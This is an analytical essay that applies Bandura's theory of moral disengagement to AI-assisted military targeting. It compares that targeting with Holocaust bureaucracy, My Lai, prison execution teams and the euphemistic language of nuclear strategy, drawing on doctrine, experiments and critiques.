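# Moral disengagement in automated and bureaucratic killing

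## The eight mechanisms and the path from a name to a strike

Moral disengagement is switching off self-condemnation for harm one does while keeping the same moral standards. The Stanford psychologist Albert Bandura developed the concept to explain how people who believe cruelty and killing are wrong can take part in them and still think well of themselves. Many of his examples come from war and state executions, where large organizations do the killing and most of the people involved handle only part of the work. Armed forces now also use software that searches surveillance data for people, vehicles and buildings to attack, and an officer accepts or rejects what it proposes. On Bandura's account, ranks, offices and procedures made killing easier on the conscience long before this software existed, and critics argue that the software does so too. To judge whether it adds to the effect, we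 need to compare killing with and without it, looking at both what goes on in people's minds and how a strike comes about.

### How people switch off self-condemnation

Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, begins with ordinary self-control. People take on moral standards as they grow up. They watch what they do, judge it against those standards, and reward or punish themselves with self-respect or self-contempt. Bandura calls these rewards and punishments self-sanctions. They work in advance, because someone who expects to despise himself for an act will usually not do it. But the standards affect conduct only when self-sanctions are active, and people can apply them strictly to one kind of act and not to another, so a man can be scrupulous with his neighbours and ruthless at work without changing what he believes.

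Bandura describes eight mechanisms of moral disengagement and groups them by whether they act on the conduct itself, the person's own part in it, the outcome, or the victim.

Three of the eight mechanisms change how the conduct looks. Moral justification presents a harmful act as serving a worthy end. Bandura's main example is the soldier. Training leaves the soldier's personality and standards intact but changes the meaning of killing, which becomes the defence of a country or the defeat of an oppressor. Advantageous comparison sets the act beside something worse, often by calculating that peaceful means would fail and that violence will prevent more suffering than it causes. Bandura distrusts such calculations because they rest on guesses about the future and because people who already prefer force tend to judge the threat more serious. Euphemistic labelling names the act in neutral, technical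 or pleasant words. Soldiers "waste" people, aircrew go out "servicing the target" (the military term for attacking it), and dead civilians become "collateral damage". Leaving the agent out of a sentence can have the same effect, because it then identifies nobody to blame. Bandura thinks these three mechanisms together are the most powerful of the eight, because they not only remove guilt but also let people take pride in the work.

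Displacement of responsibility, one of the mechanisms that concern the agent, means seeing a harmful act as decided by someone or something else, such as a superior, a rule or a machine. Including machines extends Bandura's theory, since he wrote about human authorities. In his account, people shed responsibility most readily when a legitimate authority accepts it. A program cannot accept responsibility, and whether people shift it onto one anyway is an empirical question.

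In his view, the best functionaries feel a strong duty to their superiors but no accountability for the effects of what they do. Conscientious work in a military office is therefore no sign that self-sanctions are operating. Superiors seldom accept responsibility as openly as a laboratory experimenter does. They hint at what they want and avoid asking questions whose answers might incriminate them.

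Diffusion of responsibility spreads a harmful act over so many people or steps that nobody feels responsible for it. Group decisions have this effect, and so does the division of labour, which shifts people's attention from the purpose of the work to how efficiently they do their own part.

The mechanism that concerns the outcome is to ignore, minimize or dispute the harm. This is easier when the victim is far away or cannot be seen or heard. Bandura concludes that disengagement is easiest for people in the middle of a hierarchy, who neither make the decision nor face its results. Most people who prepare a modern air strike are in that position.

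Dehumanization means treating people as less than human, as animals, objects or data. Bandura's examples are mostly insults ("savages", "worms"), but he also lists bureaucracy and automation among the conditions that lead people to deal with one another impersonally. The remaining mechanism is blame, in which perpetrators claim that the victims brought the harm on themselves or that circumstances left no choice.

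Bandura (2002), in *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, stresses that the eight mechanisms work together and take hold gradually. People begin by doing mild harm that makes them somewhat uncomfortable. As they repeat it, the discomfort fades and the act becomes routine. Bandura also places part of the process in organizations whose lines of authority displace and diffuse responsibility no matter who holds the posts. Much of his evidence comes from laboratory studies of obedience and accounts from perpetrators.

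### Engaged in the mission, disengaged in carrying it out

In *Disengaging morality from robotic war*, an article on armed drones, Bandura (2017) claims that the three mechanisms that act on conduct engage a person's morality in the mission while disengaging it in carrying the mission out. On this account, a morally disengaged person need not be cold.

An analyst who compiles files on a unit that fires rockets at towns may believe, with good reason, that destroying the unit will save lives. That belief is an expression of her conscience, and it keeps her working through long shifts. It can also lead her to prejudge whether the man in a given file belongs to the unit and who else is asleep in his house. Her moral seriousness about the war is therefore weak evidence of her moral attention to a particular strike.

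Some justifications for killing are true. Bandura grants that no absolute prohibition on military force exists and that nations may defend themselves. If every reason for killing counted as disengagement, no case could count against the theory. It is more useful to look at how a reason affects the person who holds it. If someone believes in the war but still checks identities, wants to know how many civilians died, and would refuse a bad order, their justification has not disengaged their moral standards.

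### From nomination to assessment

The US military has published the outline of its procedure for choosing and attacking targets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual for all the US services, describes a cycle of six phases, which can overlap, from setting the commander's objectives to assessing the damage. A new edition followed in 2024, and the U.S. Air Force's *Support to Unit Level Targeting* (2026) still assigns duties under the same six phases. The monitoring group Airwars, with the AI Now Institute, produced *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a useful guide to what machines can now do in this process. It follows a fictional strike on an invented man, Christo. The strike uses technology that Airwars reports advanced militaries already use, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

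**Nomination.** Subordinate commands, national agencies and the commander's own staff propose targets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary. NATO's broader definition explicitly includes persons and groups of people, and the United States has entered a reservation about that breadth. American databases, which once listed only facilities, nonetheless came to list individuals as well, and analysts file each target folder under an alphanumeric code. Dehumanization of the object-and-data kind was therefore possible before any machine proposed targets, because a person could already enter the process as a function and a number. Software can now make the first suggestion too. In the Airwars story, algorithms compare satellite images and mark twelve sites of unusual activity in a month, including a disused community centre where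 unmarked trucks come and go. Each mark is a machine recommendation, meaning a software output that proposes a person, place or weapon for a strike that a human then approves or rejects. Displacement of responsibility is possible here because no colleague had to select the building and explain why.

**Identification.** Intelligence analysts establish who or what the target is. Commanders can ask the intelligence agencies to vet a target when the risk of a mistake is high, but vetting is optional. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say the agencies' answers are meant to clarify the risk, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike". That is almost a rule against diffusion of responsibility, but a commander who gets a reassuring reply may still feel that the agency shares responsibility for the strike.

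In the Airwars story, a phone enters the monitored area, a program translates an intercepted text message, and a second program links the phone to Christo. A scoring system uses his calls, his social media and facial-recognition cameras to rate from 1 to 10 how likely he is to belong to the enemy force. He scores seven, the lowest score that counts as membership. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips some of it and confirms the rating.

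This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It differs from displacement of responsibility, although the two can reinforce each other. Automation bias is a failure of judgment that can occur even in someone who feels wholly responsible for the result. Displacement can also occur without it, as when an analyst checks every line but still feels that the machine decided. The deadline in the story may also explain the quick approval, since an analyst with three minutes might approve a human colleague's summary just as quickly.

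**Target package.** Targeteers, the American term for trained targeting staff, assemble a file on the proposed target that covers its location, identity, legal basis, expected damage and suggested weapon. Staff at one level condense large electronic folders into briefs, and according to the U.S. Air Force, targeteers in flying units construct "target folders or packages" to brief mission planners and aircrew. An early analyst's doubt can be lost at any of these points without anyone deciding to remove it, which is a plain example of diffusion of responsibility. Software can now write some of this material. In the Airwars story, it generates the intelligence report on Christo that goes to command.

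It also combines work that used to be done in separate programs. In 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff noted that no single tool automated the whole process. Eight years later the Pentagon's AI chief said that the Maven Smart System, the US military's platform for combining data and supporting targeting, had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Using one platform might reduce the diffusion of responsibility by leaving a clearer record of who did what, or increase it by obscuring where one person's work ends and the next person's begins.

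**Damage estimate.** Trained analysts match a weapon to the target and estimate the harm to civilians and their property. Computers did much of the weapon matching before the current wave of AI. The main risk at this stage is distortion of consequences, because people can focus on a tidy estimate instead of the deaths it refers to. Advantageous comparison follows easily once the harm is a number to weigh against a military gain. The Joint Chiefs of Staff anticipated part of this. They rule out deciding a strike "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process", and they send targets above a set level of concern to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

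**Legal review.** A military lawyer advises the commander on the law of war, including proportionality, the rule that expected harm to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The commander makes the decision. A computer can search the no-strike list, a database of protected sites, but weighing lives against military advantage is a judgment that someone has to answer for. People can displace responsibility at this step without a machine, by saying "Legal cleared it." Moral justification also comes easily when people take lawful to mean right.

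**Approval.** For planned strikes, the commander approves, rejects or amends a ranked list of targets, and can delegate the task. Approval is faster for fleeting targets. A crew whose aircraft carries both sensors and weapons can find, track and attack with a much shorter approval process, on intelligence that may be less detailed. Software can propose the target, rank it and show the approver the supporting evidence, so this is where critics most expect people to displace responsibility onto a machine.

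*Don't blame me* (2026), a paper on human oversight in safety-critical work, describes a dilemma. Decision support that restricts an overseer's options can make the work safer, but it also weakens the causal link between the overseer's actions and any harm, and in extreme cases makes the overseer a scapegoat. Such an overseer may be right to feel less responsible. Displacement of responsibility, in Bandura's sense, requires a person who could have refused but no longer recognizes this.

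**Strike.** Aircrew, drone crews or troops on the ground attack. They must keep checking the target's identity until the weapon is on its way, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be lawful. Software can recognize objects in the video they watch. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the Maven programme, describes a case from the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. While most American sensors were pointed at his compound, Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The vehicle carried three friends who had finished a day's work at an olive press. Two died, and the third, a father of five named Barakat, lost his right arm.

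Dehumanization can occur at this step when a screen shows people only as a category, such as "vehicle". Viewers can also blame the people in a car close to a raid, because they seem to have chosen to be there.

**Assessment.** Crews and analysts establish whether the weapon hit and what it did to the target. Unit targeteers review weapon video and support assessments of collateral damage. Airwars lists assessment among the stages at which militaries use AI. The initial assessment covers the target's physical state or ability to function, so harm to bystanders can go unrecorded unless somebody looks for it. After Barisha, Shabibi writes, the US military rejected Barakat's claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. If an organization never establishes that it harmed a civilian, the people who took part have no established harm to blame themselves for.

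### Decision support and autonomous weapons

In all of these steps, the software is a decision-support system, which gathers data and makes proposals but does not release weapons. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets on its own. The Joint Chiefs of Staff use nearly the same term as "decision-support system" for targeting automation, and warn against the temptation to rely on it for expertise.

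The difference between autonomous weapons and decision support affects which choices people can morally disengage from. No one approves an autonomous weapon's individual targets, and the human choices are made earlier, by the people who design the weapon, set its limits and deploy it. With decision support, a named officer approves the target, so formal responsibility is fairly clear, though the officer may feel it only weakly. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests language models on military decisions, identifies two objections in the debate over decision support, that nobody should reduce persons to objects of calculation and that decisions about basic rights must come from accountable human deliberation. In Bandura's terms, these are worries about dehumanization and about displaced or diffused responsibility, and keeping a human at the approval step does not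 by itself answer either. An officer who approves every proposal within seconds might cause the same deaths as an autonomous weapon would, but he could still have refused, so his self-sanctions remain relevant.

### When a mechanism counts as stronger

To show that machine recommendations strengthen a mechanism, researchers must find that it is stronger where an army used them than in comparable killing without them, and rule out policy, tempo and anger as causes of the difference. Looser rules can raise the number of civilian deaths an officer accepts. A faster pace leaves less time for each file, whether a person or a machine compiled it. Soldiers whose friends have just died can dehumanize an enemy even when no machine is involved.

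Somalia shows how hard the test is to pass. Shabibi reports that Maven's AI arrived at Baledogle airbase there in December 2017 and that civilian harm rose after its introduction. A companion article, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), finds no evidence for the advocates' view that the system reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is a real problem for the advocates, but it is much weaker evidence about moral disengagement. The number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven aided remains classified, and Maven's integration lead told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars, so the effect of software is hard to isolate there. Deaths can also rise because of mistakes by people who are not morally disengaged.

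The cleanest evidence would come from giving similar people the same decision at the same speed, with some advised by a machine and others by a human. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses a design like this, in which members of the US Military Academy and the general public do a hypothetical target-identification task with help from an algorithm or a human analyst. But it measures what people decide, which is only indirect evidence of how responsible they feel. Real wars offer no such controls, so the nearest substitute is testimony from people who did the same job before and after the machines arrived, read alongside the dates on which their orders changed.

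## Explaining ordinary perpetrators, from the Eichmann trial to execution teams (1961–2006)

Decades before software proposed targets, scholars were trying to explain how ordinary officials take part in mass killing. Their first case was the Nazi murder of about six million Jews, which required lawyers, accountants and railway clerks as well as gunmen and camp guards. In 1961 an Israeli court tried Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who had organized deportations to the death camps. That year the political scientist Raul Hilberg published *The Destruction of the European Jews*, based largely on German office records.

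### Paperwork, orders and distance

Hilberg described the killing as a step-by-step administrative process in which officials defined who counted as a Jew, took Jews' property, forced them into ghettos, and finally deported and killed them. The civil service, the army, industry and the Nazi Party all supplied staff, and no single agency ran the whole process. The state railway billed for deportees by the kilometre, at half fare for children under ten, and its clerks worked out these bills with the same skills they used for any other group booking.

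Hilberg also listed what the participants told themselves. Some cited orders from superiors. Some separated their duty from their feelings and insisted that they had nothing against Jews personally. Others held that the next man's work was criminal but their own was not, or reasoned that no one man could destroy the Jews alone. Bandura later called such reasoning displacement and diffusion of responsibility. Hilberg had found it in records of real killing and was not trying to confirm a theory of self-sanctions.

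The philosopher Hannah Arendt reported on the Eichmann trial for *The New Yorker* and published *Eichmann in Jerusalem* in 1963. She described a man who spoke in clichés and office jargon and seemed unable to think from anyone else's standpoint. Her phrase "the banality of evil" referred to Eichmann himself and was not meant to minimize his crimes or excuse him. She rejected the defence that he had been a cog in a machine, since a court tries a person, and she agreed that he should hang. Her account does not fully match Bandura's. She thought Eichmann's conscience had worked normally for about four weeks and then reversed, so that only disobedience would have troubled him. On that reading, he had replaced his moral standards, whereas a morally disengaged person still has them.

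In *Violence without Moral Restraint* (1973), written with the Vietnam War in mind, the Harvard social psychologist Herbert Kelman asked what weakens the restraints that normally stop people from killing the defenceless. He named three processes. The first is authorization, in which an order or a hint from a legitimate authority makes ordinary morality seem not to apply. The second is routinization, in which an organization breaks the killing into steps so regular that no one has occasion to ask whether to do it at all. The third is dehumanization, which takes away victims' identity as particular people and their place in a community of people who matter to one another. He thought dehumanization also damaged the killers, who lose the habit of acting as moral agents. Bandura does not list routinization separately among his eight mechanisms, though he describes something like it when he writes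 about harm becoming routine. The distinction is useful because routinization depends on repetition, and a person can slip into it without believing anything false about the victim or the order.

The massacre at My Lai in 1968, where an American platoon killed about 500 villagers, became the standard case for this kind of analysis. Bandura also uses it to show moral restraints working. Hugh Thompson, a young helicopter pilot, flew over the village during the killing and saw a soldier shoot a wounded girl whom Thompson had just marked for medical help. A little later he saw a terrified woman holding a baby, with another child clinging to her leg. He put his helicopter between the troops and the remaining villagers, told his gunner to fire on the Americans if they attacked, and called in other helicopters to fly a dozen people out. He later said he had a son at home about the same age as a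 small boy they pulled from a ditch.

The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman made the broadest claim, arguing in *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989) that modern organization produces moral distance whatever its purpose. Long chains of tasks separate people from the results of their work. Discipline leads them to ask whether a job is done well instead of whether it is right, and they come to treat the people at the far end of the chain as quantities to manage. Bauman believed that moral concern arises from closeness to others, so he thought any efficient bureaucracy would tend to weaken it. He called modern civilization a necessary but not sufficient condition of the Holocaust.

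My Lai and the Rwandan genocide of 1994 are hard to reconcile with Bauman's argument, because they show that mass killing does not require distance. The soldiers at My Lai stood next to their victims, and in Rwanda many people killed neighbours with machetes. The argument is more convincing about people who would never have killed by hand but who kept the deportation trains running.

### Killers who believed in it

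Historians have objected that this literature portrays the perpetrators as too detached, and Eichmann is one of their best examples. In *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011), the philosopher and historian Bettina Stangneth examined the notes he wrote and the interviews he gave in Argentina in the 1950s, when he was free and among fellow Nazis. In them he boasted of his work and regretted that it had not gone further. His appearance as a dull functionary in the Jerusalem courtroom was at least partly a defence strategy. Arendt's general idea may still hold, even though Eichmann was a poor example of it.

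A second dispute concerned Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of fewer than 500 mostly middle-aged Germans who shot at least 38,000 Jews in occupied Poland. Before their first massacre, at Józefów in July 1942, the commander offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. Only about a dozen stepped forward at once. Christopher Browning, in *Ordinary Men* (1992), put most weight on conformity and deference. Daniel Goldhagen, in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), used much of the same evidence to argue that the men killed because they hated Jews and thought the killing right. Neither explanation relied on distance, since the men shot people at arm's length. Browning's account still gives Bauman some support, because division of labour helped the unit to carry on, although it had not made the first massacre possible. Józefów left many of the men badly shaken, and in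 later operations they mostly rounded up and guarded victims while auxiliaries did much of the shooting, which the policemen found far easier to bear.

Bandura accepts Goldhagen's evidence and fits it into his theory by adding that cultural hatred lowers the threshold for disengagement, but I doubt the evidence fits that easily.

Moral disengagement theory applies to people who would otherwise have balked at the killing, not to convinced Nazis who thought it right to kill Jews and so had no self-condemnation to switch off. Some evidence suggests that the organizers expected to need reluctant people. Bandura retells a story from the Auschwitz survivor Primo Levi in which someone asks a camp commandant why the Nazis went to such lengths to degrade people they were about to kill. The commandant answers that it made the work easier for those who ran the gas chambers, which makes sense only if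 the operators still had standards that could trouble them.

### Shared blame and overheard insults

It is hard to separate one influence from another using records and testimony. Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson tried to do so in an experiment published in 1975. As Bandura describes it, participants supervised a group of problem solvers and had ten occasions to punish poor work with electric shocks of varying strength. They did not know that nobody received the shocks. Some supervisors set the punishment individually and others set it jointly. In both arrangements, some supervisors heard the problem solvers described as decent people, some heard them described as animals, and some heard no description. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Bad Apples or Bad Barrels?*, the psychologist Philip Zimbardo recalls that the participants merely overheard the remark about animals.

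Supervisors gave stronger shocks when they shared the responsibility, and stronger shocks to the dehumanized group than to the humanized one. The shocks were much stronger when both conditions applied. The researchers also varied whether the shocks improved performance. Supervisors kept the shocks mild for the humanized group even when they reliably improved its performance. With the dehumanized group, supervisors increased the shocks when they failed, and took the failure as more proof that its members deserved them.

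The researchers decided who heard the insult and who shared responsibility, so the experiment supports a causal claim that interviews with perpetrators cannot. Both came before the harm, so neither could be an excuse invented later. Bandura cites similar support for euphemistic labelling from a 1975 experiment by Edward Diener and colleagues, in which people acted more cruelly when the aggression had a sanitized name. He also cites a 1970 study by Harvey Tilker as evidence that a strong sense of personal responsibility does little to restrain people who cannot see the harm they cause. That result suggests that naming a responsible officer may not be enough to restrain remote killing.

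All of this happened in laboratories, over short periods, with no deaths. Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025) also point out, in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*, that supervisors in the 1975 study who heard the problem solvers called a "rotten, animalistic bunch" presumably came to dislike them too. Dislike alone might have produced the stronger shocks.

To separate the effects of dehumanization and dislike, Landry and colleagues combined 120 existing studies with 128,022 participants. Dehumanization correlated with support for violence at 0.35, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, while dislike correlated with it at only 0.16. When they put both into the same statistical model, only dehumanization predicted support for violence. But most of those studies had used a weak measure of dislike, cold feelings towards a group, and 97%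 of the results came from the United States, Britain and Germany. So the team surveyed another 3,773 people, including Russians and Ukrainians during their war and Israelis and Palestinians in November 2023, and also asked about hatred, disgust and contempt. Dehumanization predicted support for violence in all seven samples, most strongly among Ukrainians and most weakly among Indian Hindus. Of the respondents who rated the other group well below fully human and answered a follow-up question, 59% said they meant it literally.

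Landry and colleagues also ran an experiment on 753 Americans, some of whom read and watched material in which Russian soldiers expressed remorse about invading Ukraine. Compared with people who saw nothing, this group dehumanized Russian soldiers less and supported war crimes against them less, and both differences were moderate. But the material also reduced dislike, and the claim that reduced dehumanization explains most of the lower support for war crimes is based on a statistical model of answers that people gave in a single sitting.

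This is good evidence that dehumanization is more than strong dislike. It bears less directly on military targeting than it may seem to, because participants in these studies only stated attitudes and did not harm anyone. More importantly, the studies concern blatant dehumanization, mostly of the kind that likens people to animals. An analyst can handle a man as an alphanumeric code without thinking of him as an ape. Landry and colleagues say that subtler forms, such as overlooking that someone has a mind, may have different effects.

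### Violence that seems deserved

Across five experiments, Tage Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham (2017) found that dehumanizing victims increased instrumental violence but did not affect moral violence. They explain the difference in *Our Enemies Are Human. That's Why We Want To Kill Them*, published in Behavioral Scientist. A robber who shoots someone for money, an example of instrumental violence, has no wish to hurt that person, and it helps him not to think of the victim as human. Moral violence includes revenge, where the attacker wants the victim to suffer and understand why, which requires seeing the victim as human.

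The opposite claim, that seeing victims as human makes people more willing to punish them, has weaker support. Chicago Policy Review's *How Our Perceptions of Victims’ Humanity Increases Some Violence, But Not All* calls the evidence inconclusive. There is also evidence against drawing the line so sharply. In the three studies in *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice*, people who felt more anger, disgust and contempt towards criminals also dehumanized them more. Landry and colleagues add that thinking of an enemy as less than human can make him seem beyond reform and make killing him seem like a duty. Dehumanization might therefore motivate violence as well as remove an obstacle to it, and only removing the obstacle is moral disengagement.

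An air strike can involve both kinds of violence. The officers may want the commander of a rocket unit dead because of what he has done, while nobody wants to kill the family upstairs. If Rai and colleagues are right, dehumanization should matter more for the family, who die because the strike is aimed at someone else, than for the commander, whom the officers can hate as a fully human enemy. This prediction gives a reason to look separately at how armies describe targets and how they describe bystanders.

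### Conscience or conviction

Alfred McAlister, Bandura and Steven Owen (2006) applied the theory outside the laboratory, to public support for war. They were partway through a random-dial telephone survey across the United States when the attacks of 11 September 2001 happened. Moral disengagement was higher after the attacks than before. People with higher moral disengagement were more in favour of immediate strikes on suspected terrorist sanctuaries and the bombing of Iraq. In the researchers' statistical model, the attacks raised support for force entirely through moral disengagement.

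The accident of timing makes the first finding fairly strong, since little else could have changed opinion so fast. The link from disengagement to support for bombing is only a correlation, and the way researchers in this field measure disengagement may inflate it. McAlister had earlier developed the Peace Test, which *Moral Disengagement and the Support for Military Force* describes as a list of 15 conditions, with respondents saying how far they agree with using force under each. People who accept force under many conditions will tend to support a particular bombing campaign, so it is hard to tell from this whether anyone has morally disengaged.

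The psychologists Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer made this objection to the theory as a whole in 2018, in a review of Bandura's book on moral disengagement. In the 2006 survey, saying that military force is justified when it prevents more suffering than it causes counted as disengagement. Dahl and Waltzer reply that someone might sincerely believe this, and they doubt that anyone would lose self-respect by calling the Allied landings in Normandy justified. People often hold principles that conflict. In their own research, many who thought it permissible to sacrifice one life to save five remained torn about it, which would be unexpected if they had disengaged from one of their principles. Dahl and Waltzer also argue that researchers rely on their own moral views without acknowledging it. A juror in a capital trial who feels bound by the judge's instructions is displacing responsibility only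 if jurors ought to see their role differently, and no psychological experiment can establish that.

Bandura replied that theories of moral reasoning leave out the gap between what people think and what they do. His point is fair, but it does not answer the complaint about measurement. *An examination of social psychological factors*, a study of the American death penalty, gives the critics some support. Only a few aspects of moral disengagement seemed to play a part in respondents' attitudes. Whether the death penalty expressed their values mattered far more, and people who supported it for that reason were unlikely to change their minds when they learned about its failures.

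The critique applies most strongly to moral justification, because people who sincerely hold a belief and people who adopt it for convenience can give the same answer on a questionnaire. It applies much less to diffusion of responsibility, at least as the 1975 experiment tested it, because the researchers varied whether participants shared responsibility and measured what they did.

### The execution teams

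Prison staff who carry out death sentences work in conditions closer to those of a military organization, because their killing is lawful, planned, divided into tasks and part of a job. *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process* (Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo, 2005) compared three groups of staff at penitentiaries in three Southern states. Execution teams did the killing, support teams comforted the families of the victims and the condemned prisoner, and the other guards had no part in executions.

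Michael Osofsky began interviewing prison guards as a teenager in New Orleans. He had done 246 interviews by the time he graduated from Stanford in 2003, according to *Cómo se enfrentan tareas moralmente reprochables*, an article in the Argentine newspaper La Nación. Staff rated how much they agreed with 19 statements, which included an appeal to the biblical rule of an eye for an eye and the claims that executions now minimize suffering and that murderers have forfeited the right to live.

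The execution teams scored highest on moral, social and economic justifications, on disavowing personal responsibility and on dehumanization. Both the support teams and the uninvolved guards rejected moral disengagement, but the support teams did so more firmly, even though they were closer to the execution. Disengagement therefore seems to have depended more on what people did than on how close they were. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Stanford Psychologists Study Impact of Executions on Prison Staff* summarizes the result as disengagement rising the closer staff are to the execution, which does not fit the support teams' scores.

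In an encyclopedia entry, *Moral Disengagement in State Executions*, Bandura describes how five people strap the prisoner down, one each for the left leg, the right leg, the left arm and torso, the right arm and torso, and the head. A guard at San Quentin in California who had strapped down legs for 126 executions said that he had never pulled the trigger and was not the executioner. In 2000, the *New York Times* reporter Sara Rimer described a Texas warden who stood at the prisoner's head and signaled to an anonymous executioner in the next room, who then injected the drugs.

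People involved in capital cases also shift responsibility to others in the legal process. Execution team members told the researchers that judges and juries had made the decision. According to the same entry, jurors in capital cases tend to feel that their instructions compelled the verdict, and they expect appeal judges to settle the matter. Some doubt the execution will ever take place. A retiring warden thought there would be fewer executions if jurors had to draw straws to see who would start the injection.

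The study cannot establish that taking part in executions causes moral disengagement. The researchers did not assign anyone to a team, and guards who already believed in the death penalty may have been more willing to join one and stay. Psychiatric News' *Researcher Enters Minds Of Death-Row Officers* gives some reason to suspect this, reporting that most of the 50 death-row staff Osofsky interviewed earlier worked there by choice. Burl Cain, the Louisiana penitentiary warden who gave the order for lethal injections there, also helped with the research, so staff may have leaned towards the official reasons in their answers.

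Bandura's best evidence of change over time concerns the support staff, who became more disengaged as they took part in more executions. He himself offers another explanation, which is that support staff spend hours with the families of murder victims and hear in detail how their relatives died. Someone who comes to favour the death penalty after such conversations may be responding to moral concern for the victims rather than disengaging from her moral standards. A comparison of newer and more experienced staff could also show the same trend simply because those with doubts had left.

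It is also hard to say whether the justifications came before the killing or after it. Bandura holds that people ordinarily justify harmful conduct to themselves before they engage in it. But the San Quentin guard recalled that strapping in the legs never bothered him at the time. He would think about it when he got home, until the thoughts went away and it became "just another job". A man may well use the same words to justify the act beforehand and to live with it afterward, so researchers cannot distinguish the two from a questionnaire he fills in years later. The division of tasks is easier to date, because the prison assigned the straps before the killing.

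Disengagement does not protect everyone. One team member said of his later executions, "It affected me that it didn't affect me." The Death Penalty Information Center's *Hidden Casualties* reports that a former executioner in South Carolina killed himself and that two members of the state's execution team sued the corrections department, saying it had pressed them to take part without mental health support. Both plaintiffs have lasting disabilities from post-traumatic stress disorder and depression.

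### Killing by procedure as a baseline

Despite its limits, the execution study is a useful picture of lawful killing by procedure, with tasks divided among staff and no advice from machines. All eight of Bandura's mechanisms appear in it. Some staff said getting to know the prisoners made the job harder. They also took pride in doing their part well, which fits Hilberg's and Bauman's accounts.

An execution is in several respects easier on the conscience than an air strike. The execution team knows exactly who will die, and no bystanders are at risk. A court has heard evidence and a defence, and appeals have usually taken years. A guard who says that the decision was not his is partly right, because identifiable people with legal authority made and signed it. A targeting officer may have only minutes to decide, using a file that nobody has challenged on the target's behalf and an estimate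 of how many other people are in the building.

An execution is harder in one respect, because the team can see and touch the person it kills. If targeting staff turned out to be more disengaged than execution teams, distance could therefore account for some of the difference. The guards' statements also limit what later testimony can prove. One guard told the researchers, "It's not up to me to say yea or nay." If an officer says much the same about a program's recommendation, that is evidence of displaced responsibility, but the program may only have taken the place of a judge, a jury or a superior.

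## The language of nuclear strategy and targeting (1950s to today)

Unlike the execution teams, who had one prisoner in front of them, nuclear planners dealt with the possible deaths of millions of people almost entirely in words and numbers. American strategists developed a vocabulary for this work from the 1950s onward, and officers who plan conventional air strikes now use some of the same terms.

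Strategists divided targets into "counterforce", meaning the enemy's weapons and command centres, and "countervalue", meaning whatever else the enemy valued, which in practice meant cities. They called two countries firing nuclear weapons at each other an "exchange". "Collateral damage" covered the people an attack would kill without aiming at them, and a "surgical strike" would supposedly destroy weapons or headquarters and leave everything nearby intact. In 1956 the US was testing hydrogen bombs about 1,000 times as powerful as the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that year that the tests were important from "a humanitarian aspect", because the new bombs produced less fallout for their size.

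*Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987) collected many such terms and compared them with the facts. Official estimates of deaths from a "surgically clean" counterforce attack ranged from 2 million to 50 million. One analyst told Cohn wryly that the Air Force "doesn't target people, it targets shoe factories", because an army needs boots.

### Learning to speak like a strategist

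Carol Cohn was one of 48 college teachers at a summer workshop on nuclear strategy in 1984. She then spent a year at a university centre for defence technology and arms control, where she attended lectures, talked with analysts and interviewed students in training. She had expected the men she met to be cold-blooded, but she liked many of them and found them unusually funny, intelligent and decent.

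She planned to resist the jargon by silently replacing it with plain words. But the acronyms were fun to say, and using them made her feel that she belonged and that the subject was under control. The more she talked this way, the less nuclear war frightened her. When she tried asking well-informed questions in ordinary English, the men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded, so she went back to the jargon. Then she found she could no longer express her own concerns. Anyone who said "peace" sounded like an activist, and the nearest acceptable term was "strategic stability", which refers to a balance of weapons. She could talk about nuclear weapons for days without once thinking of the people they would burn.

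IGCC, a University of California institute that published an early version of Cohn's paper, says she argued that euphemistic and chauvinistic language let strategists put off grappling with the consequences (IGCC, 2025). She did argue that, but she also thought that changing the words would not be enough. Saying "mass murder" instead of "collateral damage" might help a little, she thought, but strategists would still be reasoning about weapons, and their reasoning would have no place for human beings.

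Her best example is a 1985 magazine article about a world in which each American and Soviet missile carries a single warhead. Destroying a missile in its silo takes roughly two warheads, so an attacker uses up two missiles to destroy one. If each missile carried ten warheads, one missile could destroy five, and striking first would look more attractive. The article concluded that in the single-warhead world the aggressor "ends up worse off than the aggressed", although by then perhaps a thousand nuclear bombs would have exploded in the victim's country and none in the attacker's. The conclusion makes sense only if "worse off" means having fewer missiles left.

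Strategists can reasonably reply that they need to count surviving missiles because whether either side gains by firing first depends on that number, and arranging forces so that neither side gains might save everyone. Cohn objects that the specialists treated questions about human deaths as outside their expertise, while governments relied on that expertise to decide how to keep people safe. In Bandura's terms, this involves disregarding the consequences as well as euphemistic labelling. A planner can do it without believing anything false or hateful about the victims.

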